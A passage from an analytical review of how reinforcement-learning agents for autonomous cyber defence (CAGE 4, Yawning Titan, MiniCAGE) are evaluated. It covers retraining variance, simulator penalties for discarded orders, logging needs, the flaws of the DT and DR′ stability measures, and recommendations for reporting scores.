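They don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that a greedy agent keeps repeating an unhelpful action for as long as its observation stays the same, while a sampling agent eventually tries something else. An operator might still prefer greedy mode because it is more predictable, but KEEP would defend much worse in that mode. Teams that publish CAGE 4 scores generally don't state which mode they used, although it can affect the score more than the choice of defender does.

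### What another training run would give

Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch three times for 2,000 updates, the point at which improvement stops, judging by a comment in the released code. The three policies lost 316.7, 218.7 and 190.0 points per episode. The best and worst results are 126.7 points apart, although each is an average over four tests of 100 episodes. By comparison, the 95% interval for the released weights is 22.5 points wide.

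Only the best of the three runs matched the released weights. A researcher who trained KEEP once could have concluded either that the method works as published or that it loses about two thirds more. Two of the runs, including the worst, were still improving when training stopped, so part of the spread may be due to differences in how quickly the runs learned.

The released training program makes such checks harder. It doesn't set seeds for the processes that run its episodes, so nobody can repeat a training run exactly. It starts every training episode from the same network layout, and it generates 25 episodes per update but trains on only five. Rice and colleagues fixed the seeds and varied the layouts for their three runs, but still used five episodes per update.

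Whether further training helps can depend on the random seed. KEEP was trained three more times from the released weights, against a milder version of the disruptive attacker. The average results were 52 points worse, 70 points better and 124 points worse than with the original weights. For each policy, the direction of the change was the same in three separate tests, so luck in testing is unlikely to explain the difference.

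### Orders that the simulator discards

An action count can mislead when the simulator doesn't carry out everything the agent orders. CAGE 4 discards orders sent to a busy agent but still deducts a point for each discarded Restore. It gives no error message and records the discarded order as Sleep, the action that does nothing.

Suppose an agent orders a Restore and repeats the order at each of the next four steps, while the first Restore is still running. The machine's users experience one interruption, but the defender loses five points. The agent's outputs contain five Restores, while the simulator's record contains one Restore and four Sleeps. Counting the outputs overstates the disruption. The simulator's record gives the right number of restores, but it doesn't explain the lost points and makes the agent look idle.

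The benchmark's documentation tells agents to wait until an action finishes, but the observation it describes doesn't include whether an agent is busy. KEEP and H-MARL Expert both get this information through their own additional code. Rice and colleagues switched off those checks without changing the trained weights:

| Defender | Busy check | Restores sent per episode | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
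| KEEP | On | 77.46 | 187.32 |
| KEEP | Off | 180.91 | 286.90 |
| H-MARL Expert | On | 37.20 | 136.43 |
| H-MARL Expert | Off | 183.18 | 282.41 |

KEEP loses 99.58 more points without its check. Penalties for its extra Restore orders account for all of that loss, and the rest of its score doesn't change detectably. H-MARL Expert's loss more than doubles, but the actions it carries out don't change at any step of the 100 episodes. The defence is therefore the same, and the extra loss comes only from how the simulator penalises orders.

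Discarded orders also led Rice and colleagues to misread their own early results. Their rule, which used the true state to decide which restores to order, originally sent orders even when the responsible agent was busy. That version recovered 49% of the loss that the disruptive attacker added for KEEP, but only 14% for H-MARL Expert. They concluded that H-MARL Expert's two-level design made it harder to direct, but only 36% of the rule's orders to H-MARL Expert had run, compared with 61% for KEEP. Once the rule waited until agents were free, most of the difference disappeared (59% against 67%).

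The effect of training with the busy check can also reverse as training continues. Rice and colleagues trained four pairs of KEEP agents, one of each pair with the check and one without, and tested them all with the check on. After 100 updates, the agents trained without it were ahead in all four pairs, by an average of 1,213 points. From 200 updates onwards they were behind in all four, and after 400 they were behind by an average of 250 points. Researchers who stopped at 100 updates would have chosen the wrong design, although four pairs are few for a general conclusion.

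Stopping training too early may be a widespread problem. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security and found an average of 5.8 methodological pitfalls per paper. The most common, affecting 71.2% of papers, concerned policy convergence, or whether a policy has settled by the end of training. Only seven of the papers are about autonomous cyber defence, and the review excluded systems with several learning agents, such as the CAGE 4 defenders.

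### What a log must hold

Researchers need four entries for each agent at each step to check the measures in this field:

| Log entry | What it allows researchers to calculate | In the CAGE 4 script's record? |
|---|---|---|
| Action requested | Discarded orders and the penalties for them | No |
| Action executed | Restores that actually interrupted users | Yes |
| True state of the network | Compromised machines and the precision of restores | No |
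| Reward at that step | How much each kind of event contributed to the score | No, only the episode's total |

The log must also record whether the true state comes from before or after each action. CAGE 4 includes a function meant to break the reward down by machine, but it fails when called. Rice and colleagues suggest that the missing entries explain why nobody had reported the cost of discarded orders earlier.

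The script's total isn't fully reliable either, because it adds up the reward returned by each submission's own code, not the simulator's original reward. A submission could therefore change its own score. An open issue in the simulator's tracker describes this weakness, but there is no evidence that any team has exploited it.

### Stability during training

Bates and colleagues measure how reliably agents train with two figures adapted from Chan and colleagues. Dispersion across time (DT) describes how much an agent's reward fluctuates during training. If y(t) is the average reward at evaluation t, the calculation starts with the change since the previous evaluation:

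y′(t) = y(t) − y(t − 1).

DT is the interquartile range of these changes in reward within a sliding window, averaged over each training run and then over all runs. An agent whose reward rises from 10 to 20, 30 and 40 has changes of 10, 10 and 10, so its DT is zero. If the reward went from 10 to 40, 20 and 50, the changes would be 30, −20 and 30, and DT would be well above zero.

The second figure, DR′, describes variation between runs. For each run i, Rᵢ is the average reward over the last 20% of training. Bates and colleagues subtract a mean μ, divide by a standard deviation σ and take the interquartile range (IQR):

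R′ᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

DR′ = IQR(R′₁, R′₂, …, R′₂₅)

Lower values are meant to indicate more reliable training. These are the results for PPO agents that could place decoys, with DT in thousandths:

| Training reward | Yawning Titan, DT | Yawning Titan, DR′ | MiniCAGE, DT | MiniCAGE, DR′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPN | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| SP | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| SN | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
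| DN | 2.33 | 0.12 | Not run | Not run |
| CDN | 2.45 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.31 |

Bates and colleagues conclude from the DT values that sparse rewards make training more reliable. The difference in Yawning Titan is large, but DT depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten makes every change y′(t), and therefore DT, ten times as large, even though the task and the best policy stay the same.

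In Yawning Titan, the reward scales of the SP and DN agents differ by roughly as much as their DT values. An SP agent's total reward can range over 100 points per episode. A DN agent's can range over 100 points for every node, or 1,740 points when averaged over the five network sizes. The DN agent's range is about 17 times as wide, and its DT is about 21 times as high. Chan and colleagues recommend dividing such measures by the range of performance for this reason, but Bates and colleagues don't describe doing so. The DT values are also surprisingly small beside rewards in the hundreds, so the calculation may include smoothing or rescaling that the paper doesn't describe.

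The scale of the rewards doesn't fully explain the differences in stability. The smaller 2025 study by Bates and colleagues reported a similar measure for each network size. With the attacker moving first and no decoys, the dense reward's figure rose from 4.27 thousandths on 20 nodes to 14.97 on 50. That is a factor of 3.5, while the reward's range grew by a factor of 2.5. SP's figure stayed at zero. But with decoys and the defender moving first on 50 nodes, the dense reward's figure was 4.90 thousandths and SP's was 0.94. The dense reward's range was 50 times as wide, so relative to its range it was more stable than SP in that setup. The study also averaged the 25 training curves before measuring them, which can hide fluctuations that cancel out between runs.

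A low DT can also mean that the agent's actions hardly affect the reward. SN has the lowest DT in MiniCAGE and one of the lowest in Yawning Titan, but its agents defend worst in both.

### Variation between runs

DR′ has the opposite problem, because its normalisation can remove the variation it is supposed to measure. Bates and colleagues don't specify which runs they use for μ and σ, but the most natural reading is the 25 runs trained with the reward in question. Three invented sets of five runs illustrate this case. The last column divides the raw interquartile range by the range of performance, loosely following Chan and colleagues' advice. I assume that the agents started at zero and improved to 10 points in set A and 100 in sets B and C.

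| Set | Average reward of each run | IQR | DR′ | IQR ÷ range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| B | 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 | 20 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| C | 98, 99, 100, 101, 102 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.02 |

Sets A and B differ only by a factor of ten, and DR′ is the same for both, which could be useful for comparing rewards on different scales. But DR′ is also the same for B and C, which have the same average, although the runs in B are ten times as far apart. Anyone choosing a training method would want to know about that difference in spread. Dividing by the range of performance gives A and B the same value and C a different one.

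Normalised this way, DR′ reflects only the shape of the distribution. Runs that follow a bell curve have a DR′ of about 1.35. The much lower published values would suggest that most runs finished close together while a few finished far from the rest, not that the overall spread was small. If μ and σ instead come from all the rewards pooled, DR′ depends on each reward's scale and has the same weakness as DT.

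The published DR′ values don't clearly favour sparse rewards. SP and DN have the same value in Yawning Titan, and CDN has a lower value than SP or SPN in MiniCAGE.

The number of each reward's 25 runs that reach the best possible ground truth score is much better evidence for sparse rewards than either DT or DR′, because that score uses the same scale for every reward. On the ten-node network with decoys and the attacker moving first, all 25 SP runs and all 25 SPN runs reach it, compared with seven for DN, five for CDN and none for SN.

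But when the defender moves first without decoys, only 10 of the 25 SP runs reach the best score, against 15 for DN and 12 for CDN, while SPN still succeeds in all 25. In a later experiment, Bates and colleagues changed how PPO limits its updates and tuned some other settings, and all 25 SP runs then succeeded there. A result that seems to come from the reward may therefore depend on the training software. Researchers can also count the runs that reach the best score only when they know what that score is, which they rarely do in larger gyms.

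### Advice for reporting results

Published CAGE 4 tables often combine figures that readers can't compare. Rice and colleagues examined the competition leaderboard and the tables in four later papers, and none gave all the information needed for a comparison. The symbol ± also has different meanings. In the paper on Trident, KEEP's ±1.42 describes differences between three tests of 500 episodes each. Elsewhere the symbol describes differences between single episodes, which were between 49 and 83 points in the audit. HC-MARL's table compares a defence with seven agents against defences with five. The CAGE 2 leaderboard was clearer because its organisers ran 1,000 episodes per condition and published a confidence interval and the seed.

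Rice and colleagues propose five items to report with every score:

1. The exact weights and code, and whether the weights are the released ones or come from retraining.
2. The sampling mode, the seeds, the number of episodes and what the reported spread describes.
3. The scoring rule and scenario, including what a precision figure treats as correct.
4. The attacker.
5. Whether action counts refer to orders or executed actions, with both counts for restores, and whether every order passed through the part of the simulator that applies the restore penalty.

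Bates and colleagues make four broader recommendations. They advise designers to use sparse rewards tied to the defensive goal by default, but not rewards that appear only when the defence fails. They also recommend recording a ground truth score alongside the reward, randomising the order of moves, and reporting both worst-case risk and training reliability. They suggest DR and DT as measures of reliability, which would be more useful if reported with the range of rewards or the results of every training run.

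The guidance from Hicks and colleagues' November 2025 workshop recommends training several agents independently with different seeds and reporting confidence intervals. It also recommends examining how often the attacker strikes, which machines on the network it attacks and where the defender acts. If a gym uses turns, researchers should test whether the results depend on turn order.

All three sources agree that an average reward isn't enough and that researchers should report how much results vary. The workshop guidance and the paper by Bates and colleagues are not fully independent, because Hicks and Bates worked on both and the guidance cites their earlier studies in support of sparse rewards. The audit shares no authors with either, so its agreement is stronger evidence.

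The sources differ on how many training runs a study needs. The workshop guidance calls for several, and Bates and colleagues recommend measuring the variation between them. The audit's checklist allows a score from one set of weights if the researchers identify those weights, though the audit's own three retrainings are a strong reason to require more. Processor time may limit how many runs researchers can do, since each of those retrainings took days of it.

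Only the audit calls for separate counts of actions ordered and actions executed. The distinction matters little in CAGE 2, where every action finishes in one step. It will matter more if designers follow Hicks and colleagues' advice to build gyms where defensive actions take realistic amounts of time.
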